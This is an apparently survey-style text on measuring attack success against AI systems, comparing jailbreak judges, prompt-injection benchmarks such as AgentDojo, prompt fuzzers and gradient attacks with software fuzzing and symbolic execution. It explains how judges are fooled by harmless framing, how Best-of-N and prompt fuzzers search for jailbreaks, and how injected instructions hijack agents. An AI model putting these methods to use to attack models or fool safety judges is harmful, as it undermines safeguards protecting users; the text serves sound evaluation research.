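Researchers use different criteria for success. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, told their labellers to judge compliance and ignore whether the content would work. StrongREJECT, a widely used scoring method, also rates how specific and convincing an answer is, but it doesn't test whether the answer works, and false instructions can be both specific and convincing. A machine could test harmful computer code by running it, but testing the answers to many other requests would mean carrying out the harm. Rando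 and colleagues add that people without expert knowledge struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb describe a usable design.

### How often judge models are wrong

Early jailbreak studies searched answers for standard refusal phrases and counted every answer without one as a success. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives an example of how this fails. A model was asked for an advertisement urging children to eat laundry detergent and instead wrote a warning to parents. The warning contained no standard refusal phrase, so the method counted it as a successful jailbreak.

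Judge models read the whole answer, but their quality varies widely. Two measures of quality are *precision*, the share of a judge's reported successes that people also consider successes, and *recall*, the share of real successes that the judge finds. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured both on 596 answers labelled by three people. About 45% of the answers were harmful by these labels. The four judges were a classifier trained for the purpose and three small general-purpose chat models given a short instruction. The last column below is calculated from Gao's figures.

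| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

A paper that used the last judge could have presented the same answers as evidence of an excellent defense. Gao did not tune the instructions to the chat models, so better wording might have improved their recall.

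Bin Safi found a similar spread when eight judges were given the same 900 answers and the same instructions. The judges labelled between 1.0% and 24.8% of the answers as compliant. On a second set of 900, one small judge labelled no answers as compliant, yet it agreed with the reference judge on 78% of them. A judge that labelled every answer a refusal would have agreed nearly as often, because the reference judge had classed almost 72% of that set as refusals.

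The small judges mostly moved compliant answers into the "evasive" category. Bin Safi attributes this to the instructions, which mentioned fiction and educational overviews as signs of evasion, while many attacks present the harmful content as fiction or history. When Bin Safi left out the three small judges, the highest reported rate was only 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest, depending on the set of answers. This spread is much smaller, but a factor of two can still reverse a comparison between two defenses. The study doesn't treat any judge as correct, so it measures disagreement between judges, not error.

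Schwinn and colleagues report the most pessimistic result. They ran five attacks on four models, collected 6,642 human labels and compared them with the verdicts of four automatic judges from the literature. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, the judges were right little more than half the time. But people had labelled only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify, and left many answers that the other judge had misclassified. The four judges' accuracy would probably be higher on everything a model produces than it was on these hard cases.

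Mu's results are much more encouraging. The best of the six evaluators, JADES, splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions, scores the answer to each and adds up the scores. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of the 400 answers described above and on 95.2% of another 330, from which the compilers had removed explicit refusals. It wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed attacks in the first set as successes, and 3.9% in the second.

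Even these rates are high for an oracle. Only 73 of the 330 answers were real successes, so the published percentages imply about 67 correct reports of success and 10 false ones, or roughly one wrong report in eight. A simpler evaluator, which asks a model for a single overall verdict, had a precision of 64.7% on the same answers, so more than a third of its reports of success were wrong. Mu also points out that each collection came from researchers who had designed one of the evaluators, which may have favored their methods.

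To reduce the errors, Davis and colleagues have a language model read only the answer and infer what request it would satisfy. Their method then generates five decoys, which are similar requests for something different. It pairs the reconstructed request with each decoy and checks which of the two, if either, matches the original request. It reports a jailbreak only if the reconstruction wins most of the comparisons.

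They applied the new method to five attacks, using each of three small models as the judge. For one attack, success rates ranged from 6% to 88% across the models with an ordinary yes-or-no judge, and from 36% to 48% with the new method. Each judge also guided its own run of the attack, so the spread includes some real differences between runs. The new method rarely counted a refusal as a success, but it missed many real successes, because an answer can be harmful without containing enough detail to reconstruct the request.

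### Searching against a judge

Automated attacks make many attempts, which magnifies even a small rate of false alarms. If a judge wrongly reports success with probability q, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n failed attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

At Mu's lower false alarm rate, 3.9%, the chance of at least one false alarm reaches 98% after 100 attempts. A judge that erred once in 1,000 attempts would still almost certainly raise a false alarm within 10,000. Real errors aren't fully independent, since a judge tends to make the same mistake on similar answers, but the chance of a false alarm still rises with the number of attempts.

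Best-of-N, one of the attacks that Schwinn and colleagues studied, works by this kind of repetition. It makes small random changes to a request, collects up to 10,000 answers and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful. Under the usual rule, one flagged answer is enough to count the request as a success. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues corrected for the judge's precision. Nobody had designed the attack to deceive judges, but collecting so many answers gave them many chances to make a mistake.

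Other attacks use the judge's score to guide the search, so the attacker optimizes against two learned models, the target and the judge, and may succeed by fooling the judge. In experiments by Schwinn and colleagues, human labellers did not consistently rate answers as more harmful after longer optimization.

Judges can also err in the defender's favor. Gao took harmful answers that each judge had correctly recognized and added harmless framing without changing the harmful text. This reversed between 57% and 100% of the chat models' verdicts, but only 3.4% of the trained classifier's. A gradient-based attack on the classifier then reversed 21 of 30 verdicts. A trained judge therefore has the same weaknesses as other learned defenses. AddressSanitizer has limits too, but its verdicts don't depend on how persuasively an input is worded.

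Gao suggests correcting the reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. With a precision of 0.835, a reported 60% becomes about 50%. This corrects for false alarms on average, but not for missed successes. Precision can also change with the attack and the target, so a value from one study may not suit another. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because on some requests their four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still consistently wrong.

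### Agents that take actions

The difficulty largely disappears when the attacker wants an action rather than text. A language-model agent can read a user's email, look things up and send messages by calling software tools. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a message or a web page, hoping the agent will follow them.

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a set of simulated workplaces for testing this. A test proceeds in four steps.

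1. The benchmark sets up an environment, for example an inbox, a calendar and a file store filled with invented data.
2. It gives the agent a legitimate task, such as summarizing the day's appointments, and places the attacker's instructions in material that the agent will read along the way.
3. The agent works on the task, and its tool calls change the environment.
4. A short piece of ordinary code, called a security function, inspects the environment and returns yes or no.

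Suppose the attacker wants the user's security code. The function can check for a sent message that is addressed to the attacker and contains the code. This takes almost no computation, and an accidental match is very unlikely. Even one success matters because it gives the attacker the code. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a judge model because instructions that hijack the agent might also hijack the judge. A function that only compares addresses and text does not follow instructions in the messages it checks.

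Someone still has to write a function that checks for each of the attacker's goals, just as someone has to tell a machine who may read an online shop's invoices, but each function can be reused in many tests. AgentDojo's first version combined 27 attacker goals with 97 user tasks to make 629 test cases, which researchers can run against any agent or defense that fits the interface. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that success is precisely measurable here, but note that new tasks take a lot of work to add and that the environments are simulations.

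*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that four of five benchmarks rely mainly on fixed yes-or-no rules, which it criticizes as too coarse. One problem is that if a hijacked agent obeys the attacker's instruction to send money but sends it to the wrong account, AgentDojo's rule counts the attack as a failure. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defense against prompt injection, therefore adds a relaxed rule that also counts attempts with wrong or incomplete details.

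The gap between the two rules can be large. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases on WASP, a benchmark for web agents. Many hijacked agents were unable to finish what the attacker wanted, which WASP's designers called "security by incompetence". This protection may vanish as agents improve. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the AgentDojo benchmark also gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request, which shows whether the agent could have carried it out.

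The strict rule measures damage, and the relaxed rule measures whether the defense held. When a model complies with a harmful request but gives a useless answer, the attack succeeds only under the relaxed rule. With agents, a program can apply either rule, because both the attempt and its result leave a record.

An exact rule for judging attacks can still measure the wrong thing. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that removes suspicious instructions from the output of an agent's tools. On one benchmark, Agent Security Bench, attacks still succeeded 16% of the time. The researchers attribute these remaining successes to a rule that counts any use of an attacker's tool as a success, even though several of those tools are harmless.

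On AgentDojo, the same filter reduced the attack success rate from 58% to zero. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute this result to flaws in the benchmarks, above all their weak attacks, and do not conclude that they have solved prompt injection. They propose a stronger procedure in which a language model keeps rewriting failed attacks in response to the defense.

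## Fuzzing, and coverage as a guide to the search

Once a machine can recognize a successful attack, the simplest way to find one is to try random inputs until one succeeds. This works when successes are common, but when they are rare, the search needs some sign of progress from failed attempts. Fuzzers for programs get this sign from *coverage*, a record of which parts of the program an input exercised. Researchers have tried to build an equivalent for neural networks, with much less success.

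### Random input to UNIX utilities

Fuzzing began as a student project in a graduate operating systems class at the University of Wisconsin in the fall of 1988, and the university still keeps the original assignment online. The idea came during a storm, when a researcher who later wrote about the work was connected from home over a telephone line. The rain added stray characters to whatever the researcher typed, and some of them crashed basic programs that should have rejected them.

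Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, recreated the accident as an experiment. They wrote a program called fuzz, which produced streams of up to 100,000 random characters, and fed its output to 88 standard tools such as compilers, editors and mail programs. A second program imitated a terminal so that they could test interactive tools. After each run, a script looked for the file that UNIX writes when a program crashes. The researchers counted only crashes and hangs (runs that seemed to go on forever) as failures, and did not check whether any output was correct.

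They tested tools on seven versions of UNIX, though only a single tool on one of them. On each of the other six, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the tools crashed or hung. One of the bugs came from a programming practice that the Internet worm of 1988 had exploited as one of its ways into other computers.

Failure rates improved slowly. *Classic Fuzz Command Line*, a later account of this work, describes the results of a 1995 repeat on nine versions of UNIX as better, "but just not enough better". *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of MacOS Applications Using Random Testing* reports that only 7% of 135 command-line tools failed on Apple's Mac OS X, but 22 of 30 graphical applications crashed or hung.

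Blind fuzzing did well here because failures were common and easy to reach. A program that opens images is a harder target because it usually checks that the file starts with certain fixed bytes. Nearly all random input fails this check, so most of the program's code never runs. Fuzzers can start from a valid file and alter it slightly, but according to AFL's documentation, blind changes are still very unlikely to reach some parts of a program.

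### How AFL uses coverage

AFL (American Fuzzy Lop) deals with this by saving inputs that reach new code and mutating them to make new inputs. Its loop has six steps.

1. The user supplies one or more starting inputs, which AFL puts in a queue.
2. AFL takes the next input from the queue.
3. It trims the input as far as it can without changing how the program behaves.
4. It makes many altered copies. It flips bits, adds small numbers, inserts values that often cause trouble, such as 0 or the largest possible integer, deletes blocks, and joins pieces of different inputs.
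5. It runs the program on each copy. If the program crashes, AFL saves the copy as a finding. If the program does something new without crashing, AFL adds the copy to the queue. It discards the rest.
6. It returns to step 2.

The search depends on what counts as new in step 5. A program consists of *blocks*, stretches of instructions that always run together, and a jump from one block to another is an *edge*. When the compiler builds the program, AFL adds a few instructions at each branch point to record which edges a run takes. Edges can distinguish runs that visit the same blocks in a different order. For example, a run through blocks A, B, C, D, E and a run through A, B, D, C, E visit the same blocks, but only the second takes the edges B–D, D–C and C–E.

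AFL also records roughly how many times a run takes each edge, grouping the counts into the ranges 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. A loop that runs twice instead of once is treated as new behavior, but one that runs 48 times instead of 47 is not. This grouping keeps AFL from adding another input to the queue for every extra turn of a loop.

*Technical Details*, a design document for AFL that its successor AFL++ now hosts, compares several rules for deciding which inputs to keep. The target was patch, a tool that applies listed changes to a file, and the only starting input was a dummy text file.

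| Rule for keeping an input | Blocks reached | Edges reached |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting file only) | 156 | 163 |
| None (blind fuzzing, comparable number of rounds) | 228 | 265 |
| It reached a new block | 855 | 1,130 |
| It took a new edge | 1,452 | 2,070 |
| It took a new edge or reached a new count range (AFL) | 1,765 | 2,597 |

AFL's rule reached almost ten times as many edges as blind fuzzing. In a second test, the fuzzer started from a valid list of changes and could make only simple alterations in a fixed order. The advantage shrank to 2,040 edges against 1,409, so a good starting file can replace much of the guidance. AFL's rule also produced the only crash in that test, but one crash in one program is very little evidence that it finds more bugs, so the tables mainly show that it reaches more code.

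### A four-byte password

A small example in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2017) shows the benefit of saving partial successes. A program crashes only when its input is the four-byte word "bad!". It compares one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so each correct byte opens a new branch.

A byte has 256 possible values. If the fuzzer guesses all four bytes at random each time, the average number of tries is

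256⁴ = 4,294,967,296

Now suppose that the fuzzer saves any input that reaches a new branch, and that each try changes one randomly chosen byte of the best saved input to a random value. If the first byte is already right, the next try makes progress only if it picks the second position and the correct value for it. The chance of this is

1/4 × 1/256 = 1/1,024

Each byte therefore takes 1,024 tries on average, and all four take about 4,096. At 1,000 runs per second, the guided search takes about four seconds and the blind search about 50 days. For a password of n bytes, the averages are 256n² tries with guidance and 256ⁿ without, so the gap grows very quickly with length.

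The figure of 4,096 assumes that the fuzzer always works on the most advanced input. A real fuzzer has no way to identify which saved input will next lead to new coverage. Böhme and colleagues calculate that a fuzzer that makes 65,536 changes to each saved input before moving to the next would need about 262,000 tries, still some 16,000 times fewer than blind guessing.

They also found that real fuzzers waste most of their effort on a few paths. When AFL fuzzed nm, a tool that lists the names in a compiled program, for ten minutes, 30% of the paths it found were taken by only one input each, and 10% by 1,000 to 100,000 inputs each. The most frequently taken paths are often those that reject invalid files. Their modified version of AFL, called AFLFast, tries only a few changes to an input at first, tries more each time it returns to that input, and tries fewer when many other inputs already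 take the same path. In 24-hour runs, AFLFast exposed six previously unreported vulnerabilities about seven times faster than AFL, and three more that AFL did not expose.

This signal disappears when a program compares all four bytes in a single instruction, as many do. There is then only one branch, for a complete match, so an input with three correct bytes produces the same coverage as one with none. *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations* (2016) announced a tool that splits each such comparison into four during compilation. This restores the intermediate branches without changing what the program does, so AFL can work out the constant.

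Rewriting doesn't help if the program computes a hash, a scrambled summary of the input, and compares it with a stored value. A good hash changes completely when a single byte of the input changes, so a partial match doesn't show which bytes are right. *T-Fuzz* (Peng, Shoshitaishvili and Payer) removes such checks from the program so that the fuzzer can test the code behind them.

### New behavior is not the same as progress

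In the password example, each new branch brings the input one step closer to the crash. In most programs, nobody knows where the flaws are, and AFL keeps an input that takes a new branch whether or not it is closer to causing a failure. The new branch may lead only to a different error message.

Coverage therefore only partly meets the condition of visible progress. *A Review of Machine Learning Applications in Fuzzing* (Saavedra, Rodhouse and colleagues, 2019) likewise describes coverage metrics as heuristics that do not fully assess an input. Coverage still works well because a flawed instruction cannot cause a failure until it runs, so an input that reaches new code gives the fuzzer a chance to trigger flaws that earlier inputs could not.

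This also explains why AFL keeps a large collection of inputs. Some earlier fuzzers kept a single input and tried to maximize its coverage. In AFL++'s tests, this greedy method did no better than blind fuzzing. An input that exercises one feature of a file format often cannot exercise another, so keeping only the current best input leaves much of the program untested. AFL's queue usually grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 entries.

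### OSS-Fuzz

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to run fuzzers continuously on open-source projects, together with sanitizers such as AddressSanitizer. Five months later, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that the service had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, 264 of them potential security vulnerabilities. It was processing 10 trillion test inputs a day. If it had kept up that rate for all five months, it would have used about 1.5 trillion inputs per bug. Such a low yield is acceptable only because each run takes very little compute and no person has to look at the inputs that find no bug.

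In its latest totals, from May 2025, Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page reports more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs identified and fixed across 1,000 projects. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) puts the service's false positive rate near zero. Since July 2026, the service has also used a language-model agent to write repairs for memory errors in C and C++ projects. While the agent is being tested, Google's engineers review each repair before the project receives it.

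Someone still has to write a *fuzz target*, a short piece of code that passes the fuzzer's bytes to the part of the project under test, and keep it working as the project changes, though Google has used language models to write some fuzz targets since 2023. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) still recommends using both fuzzers and agents that read code.

### Fuzzing the code around a model

A machine learning system includes ordinary code that opens files, converts images into numbers and carries out the calculations, and this code can contain the same flaws as any other. Fuzzing it is a different task from searching for inputs on which the learned function gives a wrong answer.

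In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) looked for flaws in the code, mainly ones that silently change a system's answer. An ordinary fuzzer would not notice these failures, but their method, *steered fuzzing*, makes them visible to AFL.

1. The tester starts with an input whose correct answer is known, such as a photograph in which the image library OpenCV finds a face.
2. The tester adds code that hides ordinary crashes while the program reads the file, so that AFL ignores them.
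3. The tester adds a second piece of code that deliberately crashes the program if it finds no face.
4. AFL alters the photograph as usual, and its crash reports now point to images in which the program failed to find a face.

One of these images still clearly showed a face. A bug in the code that OpenCV used to draw the image had damaged the picture before it reached the face detector. Across OpenCV, the malware analysis tool Malheur and two other libraries, the researchers found seven bugs and judged six exploitable. Three received entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

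The added crash makes the check easy but not reliable. If AFL damages the photograph so badly that no face remains, the program still crashes, even though "no face found" is the right answer. Someone has to look at the image, and Stevens and colleagues call their technique only semi-automated.

Fuzzing transfers to this task almost unchanged because the targets are programs with branches, and developers can repair the flaws in the usual way. But fixing an image library doesn't change the model's weights, so the model remains just as vulnerable to adversarial examples. A search for adversarial examples needs a progress signal from the learned function.

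### Neuron coverage

A neural network consists of *neurons*, small units that each combine several numbers into one output. For a given network, the code that calculates these outputs usually takes the same branches for every image of the same size. AFL would then record the same coverage for a cat image, a dog image and an adversarial example.

DeepXplore, a testing system from 2017, introduced a substitute called *neuron coverage*. A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a threshold t that the tester chooses. For a set of test inputs T,

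neuron coverage = (neurons activated by at least one input in T) / (all neurons)

Suppose a network has ten neurons, one image activates neurons 1 to 4, and another activates neurons 3 to 6. Together the images activate six neurons, so coverage is 60%. Testers try to raise this figure, as they do with program code, in the hope of exercising behavior that earlier tests missed.

DeepXplore uses a form of differential testing, comparing several networks trained for the same task. It starts with an input on which they agree and follows gradients to change it, trying both to make one network disagree with the others and to activate a neuron that no test has activated yet. The disagreement serves as the oracle, and neuron coverage is meant to make the tests more varied. Because both aims influence the search, the failures DeepXplore finds don't show how much coverage contributed.

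TensorFuzz, which Odena and Goodfellow presented in 2018, is closer to AFL. It keeps a queue of inputs, alters them at random and saves those that produce new behavior. Behavior counts as new if the outputs of a chosen layer of the network, treated as a list of numbers, are far enough from those of the saved inputs. TensorFuzz found inputs that caused invalid numerical results, and inputs on which a network disagreed with a lower-precision copy of itself. Both kinds of failure have clear tests that don't require knowing the correct label.

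Many other definitions of coverage followed. *DeepGini* (2019) lists several of the main ones:

- *k-multisection coverage* divides each neuron's usual range of outputs into k equal sections and counts how many the tests reach.
- *Boundary coverage* counts outputs beyond the ends of that range.
- *Top-k coverage* counts a neuron if its output is among the k highest in its layer.

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) justifies such measures on the grounds that states which ordinary inputs rarely produce are more likely to be linked to errors on unusual inputs. Neuron coverage is included in a 2020 technical report on testing AI systems from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, according to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024).

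### Does neuron coverage find faults?

Evidence against neuron coverage appeared fairly early. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared 100 networks using 25 measures of coverage, robustness, and the strength of attacks and defenses. It found little correlation between coverage and robustness, and raising coverage did not make networks more robust. This is stronger evidence against coverage as a measure of quality than against coverage as a guide to a search. A fuzzer needs coverage only to help it find failures, and high coverage during testing doesn't by itself make a program more secure either.

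Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether neuron coverage is a good guide to the search. They modified existing attack algorithms by adding a term that rewarded inputs for activating a wider variety of neurons. Higher coverage went with fewer detected defects, less natural inputs, and wrong answers concentrated more heavily on a few classes. If neuron coverage worked as branch coverage does, the modified attacks should have produced better tests.

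One possible explanation is that activating unused neurons competes with changing the label. An attack can change the image only by a limited amount, and changes that activate an unused neuron may not affect the label. AFL doesn't face this conflict when it fuzzes a program, because it can save an input that adds coverage and look for a crash later.

Yan and colleagues (2020) found that coverage-driven testing was worse than gradient-based attacks both at uncovering defects and at making networks more robust. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated this work with additional ways of generating tests and a more realistic retraining process, and confirmed that coverage-driven methods were less effective.

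The same two studies also contain the best argument for coverage-driven methods. Retraining a network on adversarial examples from gradient-based attacks did not repair the defects that coverage-driven testing had found, so the two methods were apparently finding different failures. Retraining still did not help when the 2022 study removed the image changes that coverage-driven tools can make and gradient-based attacks cannot, so those changes do not explain the result. A tester who wants to find many kinds of failure might use both methods, even though gradient-based attacks find more failures.

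The extra failures may not be due to coverage, because coverage-driven tools differ from gradient-based attacks both in how they alter images and in which ones they keep. A fair test would use the same alterations with and without the coverage rule, as AFL's comparison on patch did.

Other researchers responded by designing better measures. Yuan and colleagues introduced one of the most prominent, Neural Coverage (NLC), in 2023. It considers how the outputs of a whole layer vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that NLC breaks two basic rules: adding a test should never lower coverage, and the order of the tests should not matter. Branch coverage obeys both rules because it counts the branches that at least one test has reached.

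Measures based on variation can easily break the first rule. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 0 and 10, the variance is 25. Adding a third test with an output of 5 lowers it to about 16.7, even though the first two tests are still in the set. Kim and colleagues also question how the original experiments decided which sets of tests were better, so NLC's strong results may be weak evidence for it.

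By October 2026, researchers had extended the question to language models. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the existing measures by what they count and how much memory and computation they need, which matters more for models this large. One early measure compares every pair of tests, so doubling the number of tests roughly quadruples the work. It also compares pairs of neurons, and large models have an enormous number of these pairs.

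### Why a branch tells a fuzzer more than a neuron

Code coverage differs from neuron coverage partly because code behind an untaken branch has not run, so no test so far could have triggered a flaw in it. By contrast, a neural network calculates every neuron's output for every input, and low outputs affect the answer just as high ones do. Ordinary photographs can activate every neuron, bringing neuron coverage to 100% before an attack begins, and an adversarial example will still fool the network through an unusual combination of outputs.

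The threshold is also arbitrary, unlike a branch. Many networks use neurons that output zero when their weighted sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. Suppose an engineer multiplies the incoming weights and bias of one such neuron by ten and divides its outgoing weights by ten. An output of 0.05 from that neuron becomes 0.5. If the threshold is 0.25, the neuron now counts as "activated" and coverage rises, even though the network still gives the same answer to every input.

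Branch coverage also depends on such details. Splitting a four-byte comparison into four one-byte comparisons changes a program's coverage without changing its behavior. But the new branches mark real steps toward the password, whereas rescaling a neuron adds no information about progress.

A better reply is that neurons of this type do have two modes, zero and not zero, and the pattern of modes across the network determines which formula the network applies to the input. These patterns are the closest thing a network has to paths through a program. But a network with only 1,000 neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, a 302-digit number. Many of these can never occur, but a fuzzer that saved every input with a new pattern might still save nearly all its inputs.

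Counting neurons one at a time has the opposite problem. If each neuron activates on a random 10% of inputs, 50 inputs are enough to activate about 99.5% of them, and further inputs can add almost nothing to the coverage. Measures such as k-multisection coverage or TensorFuzz's distances lie between these extremes, but the tester has to choose how finely to divide the outputs. In a program, the programmer has already made most of the divisions by writing branches for cases that needed different treatment.

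### Gradients as a progress signal

Learned systems have a progress signal that programs normally lack. Suppose a classifier gives an image a score of 5.0 for "cat" and 2.0 for "dog", its second choice. After a small change, the scores are 4.1 and 2.6. The label is still "cat", but the gap has halved from 3.0 to 1.5, so an attacker can see that the change helped. The gradient also shows how to change every pixel next. For a small color image, computing all 3,072 slopes takes roughly as much computation as a few runs of the classifier. Branch coverage shows only after a run that something new happened, and gives no direction for the next change.

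Fuzzing researchers have tried to gain the same advantage. *A systematic review of fuzzing based on machine learning techniques* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2019) describes NEUZZ, which trains a neural network to imitate a program's behavior. The imitation is smooth, so it has a gradient, which NEUZZ uses to choose which parts of an input to change. An attacker with white-box access to a learned defense doesn't need an imitation, because they can use the defense's own gradient.

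But a finer signal can also mislead, even without any defense. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. Compare two altered versions of a cat photograph:

- In version A, "cat" has a probability of 0.40 and nine other labels share the rest, with less than 0.07 each. The loss is 0.92 and the label is still "cat".
- In version B, "cat" has 0.48 and "dog" has 0.52. The loss is only 0.73, yet the label is "dog" and the attack has succeeded.

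An attack that kept the image with the highest loss would select the failure. The attacker can avoid this by using the gap between the top two scores instead of the loss, but has to know to do so.

Some defenses make the gradient useless. For example, a defense might round each pixel's brightness to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A very small change to a pixel at 0.24 has no effect, because the pixel still rounds to 0.2. The gradient is therefore zero, and an attack that follows it cannot move. Yet the usual bound of 8/255, about 0.03, allows the attacker to raise the pixel to 0.26, which rounds to 0.3. Successful inputs may well exist, but the gradient does not point toward them. A programmer could hinder a fuzzer in a similar way, by adding thousands of meaningless branches that fill its queue with useless inputs.

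Gradient attacks are also greedy in a way that AFL is not. Each run improves one image and can get stuck where every small step weakens the attack, even though a better image exists elsewhere within the bound, so attackers often restart from several random points. They could instead keep a varied collection of partly successful images. This might be a more useful lesson from fuzzing than neuron coverage, because it concerns how to organize the search and does not require anything in a network to resemble a branch.

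An attacker can therefore often see progress more clearly in a learned system than in a program, provided that the attacker has white-box access and the defense leaves the gradient informative. If the attacker sees only the scores, estimating each slope separately takes at least one extra run per number in the image, or about 3,000 runs per step for the small image. If the attacker sees only the final label, most small changes have no visible effect, as with the four-byte comparison.

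### Fuzzers for prompts

Attackers of language models often see only the text of the answer. Several tools apply AFL's loop to this case, including *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which names AFL as its inspiration. These tools generally start with a collection of prompts, often written by people, and use a language model to alter or combine them. They then send the results to the target, use a judge model to decide which ones worked, and save the successful prompts for further changes.

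The loop resembles AFL's, but the rule for keeping inputs is different. AFL saves inputs that reach new code, even if they don't cause a crash. A prompt fuzzer that saves only successful prompts can't use failed ones to guide its search. Against a model that refuses nearly everything, this is like having to guess all four bytes of the password at once. The method works best when some prompts already succeed and the aim is to find more, or to find ones that succeed on many different requests.

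A tool can get a finer signal by having the judge give each answer a score instead of a yes or no. The search can then build on answers that are only slightly more compliant than a flat refusal, but the judge's errors also affect every step. A tool can also sort prompts by topic or style and save the best in each category. Like coverage, this preserves variety, but the tester chooses the categories, and they may not match any real difference in how the target works.

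Prompt fuzzers are also much slower than software fuzzers. Best-of-N's limit of 10,000 answers per request is high by the standards of language models, but in 2017 OSS-Fuzz was already running a billion times as many inputs every day. A prompt fuzzer is much less able to make up for poor guesses by making more of them, so it depends heavily on the quality of its starting prompts and of the changes it makes to them. Where people wrote those starting prompts, the tool is partly automating the reuse of attacks that experts had already found by hand.

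## Solving for an input: symbolic execution and neural network verification

A fuzzer guesses inputs and keeps the ones that trigger new behavior. When few inputs can trigger a flaw, it is often quicker to read the conditions for triggering it and calculate an input that meets them. Symbolic execution does this for programs, and neural network verification does something very similar for learned systems. Both can also prove that no such input exists, which a fuzzer could only do by trying every input.

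### Path conditions

Suppose a program reads two bytes, a and b, each a whole number from 0 to 255. It fails only if a is above 10, b is below 10, and 3a + b equals 52.

A symbolic execution tool treats a and b as unknowns. At each check that depends on them, it follows both outcomes. For each route through the program it keeps a *path condition*, the list of everything that must be true of the input for the program to take that route. The path condition for the fault is

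a > 10,  b < 10,  3a + b = 52

The tool passes this list to a *constraint solver*, a program that finds values satisfying a set of formulas or reports that none exist. Here the solver might return a = 15, b = 7. Only two other pairs work, (16, 4) and (17, 1), so a random pair has a 3 in 65,536 chance of succeeding. Coverage would guide a fuzzer past the first two checks but not the last, because a sum of 51 fails it in the same way as a sum of 700.

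If the first check required a to be above 20, then 3a alone would be at least 63. The solver would report that no values work, which proves that the program can't reach the fault.

The formulas have to match the computer's arithmetic exactly. If the program kept the sum in a single byte, totals above 255 would start again from zero, and seven more pairs would cause the fault. One is a = 100, b = 8, whose total of 308 would be stored as 308 − 256 = 52.

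### KLEE and path explosion

Cadar, Dunbar and Engler (2008) tested KLEE, the best-known tool of this type, on 452 programs. Before each risky operation, such as a memory read or a division, KLEE uses the solver to check whether any input on the current path would make the operation fail. If one exists, KLEE saves it as a test that anyone can run on the original program. False reports are therefore rare, though bugs in KLEE and in its models of the operating system have caused some.

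The main experiment used COREUTILS, a set of 89 small programs for everyday jobs such as listing and sorting files. In about 89 hours, KLEE generated tests that ran more than 90% of the lines in the average program. Together, these tests covered 16.8 percentage points more of the code than the developers' own tests, which had accumulated over 15 years. KLEE found ten fatal errors in these programs, three of them more than 15 years old. It found 56 serious bugs across all 452 programs.

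KLEE could also find some wrong results that caused no crash. Cadar and colleagues used it for differential testing, with a solver choosing the inputs. KLEE compared COREUTILS programs with their counterparts in BUSYBOX, a similar set for small devices, and looked for inputs on which the two gave different results.

The main obstacle is *path explosion*. Each check can double the number of paths, so a loop that tests each of 100 characters can create up to 2¹⁰⁰ of them, a 31-digit number. With a memory limit of one gigabyte, KLEE held an average of 51,385 unfinished paths per COREUTILS program at the peak. For hostid, which only prints an identifying number for the computer, the peak was 95,982. Solving the constraints took most of the running time. KLEE usually has to stop before it has explored every path, and in that case finding no bug doesn't show that the unexplored paths are free of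 bugs.

### Starting from a real input

*Concolic execution* mixes concrete and symbolic values to keep the work manageable. The tool runs the program on a real input and records the path condition for the one route the program takes. It then reverses one of the recorded checks and uses the solver to search for an input that takes the other branch.

In the two-byte program, the tool might start with a = 20 and b = 3. The first two checks pass, but 3a + b is 63, so the tool records the path condition a > 10, b < 10 and 3a + b ≠ 52. Negating the last part gives the condition for the fault, so one ordinary run and one call to the solver are enough to find an input that triggers it.

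Real values also help when a formula is too hard to solve. Suppose a check requires a to equal h(b), where h is a scrambling function. The tool can leave b at its current value, say 3, run h to get 91, and set a to 91. This method fails if the program instead compares h(b) with a stored value, because the tool would then have to find a b that produces that value, and a good hash prevents both solvers and fuzzers from doing so.

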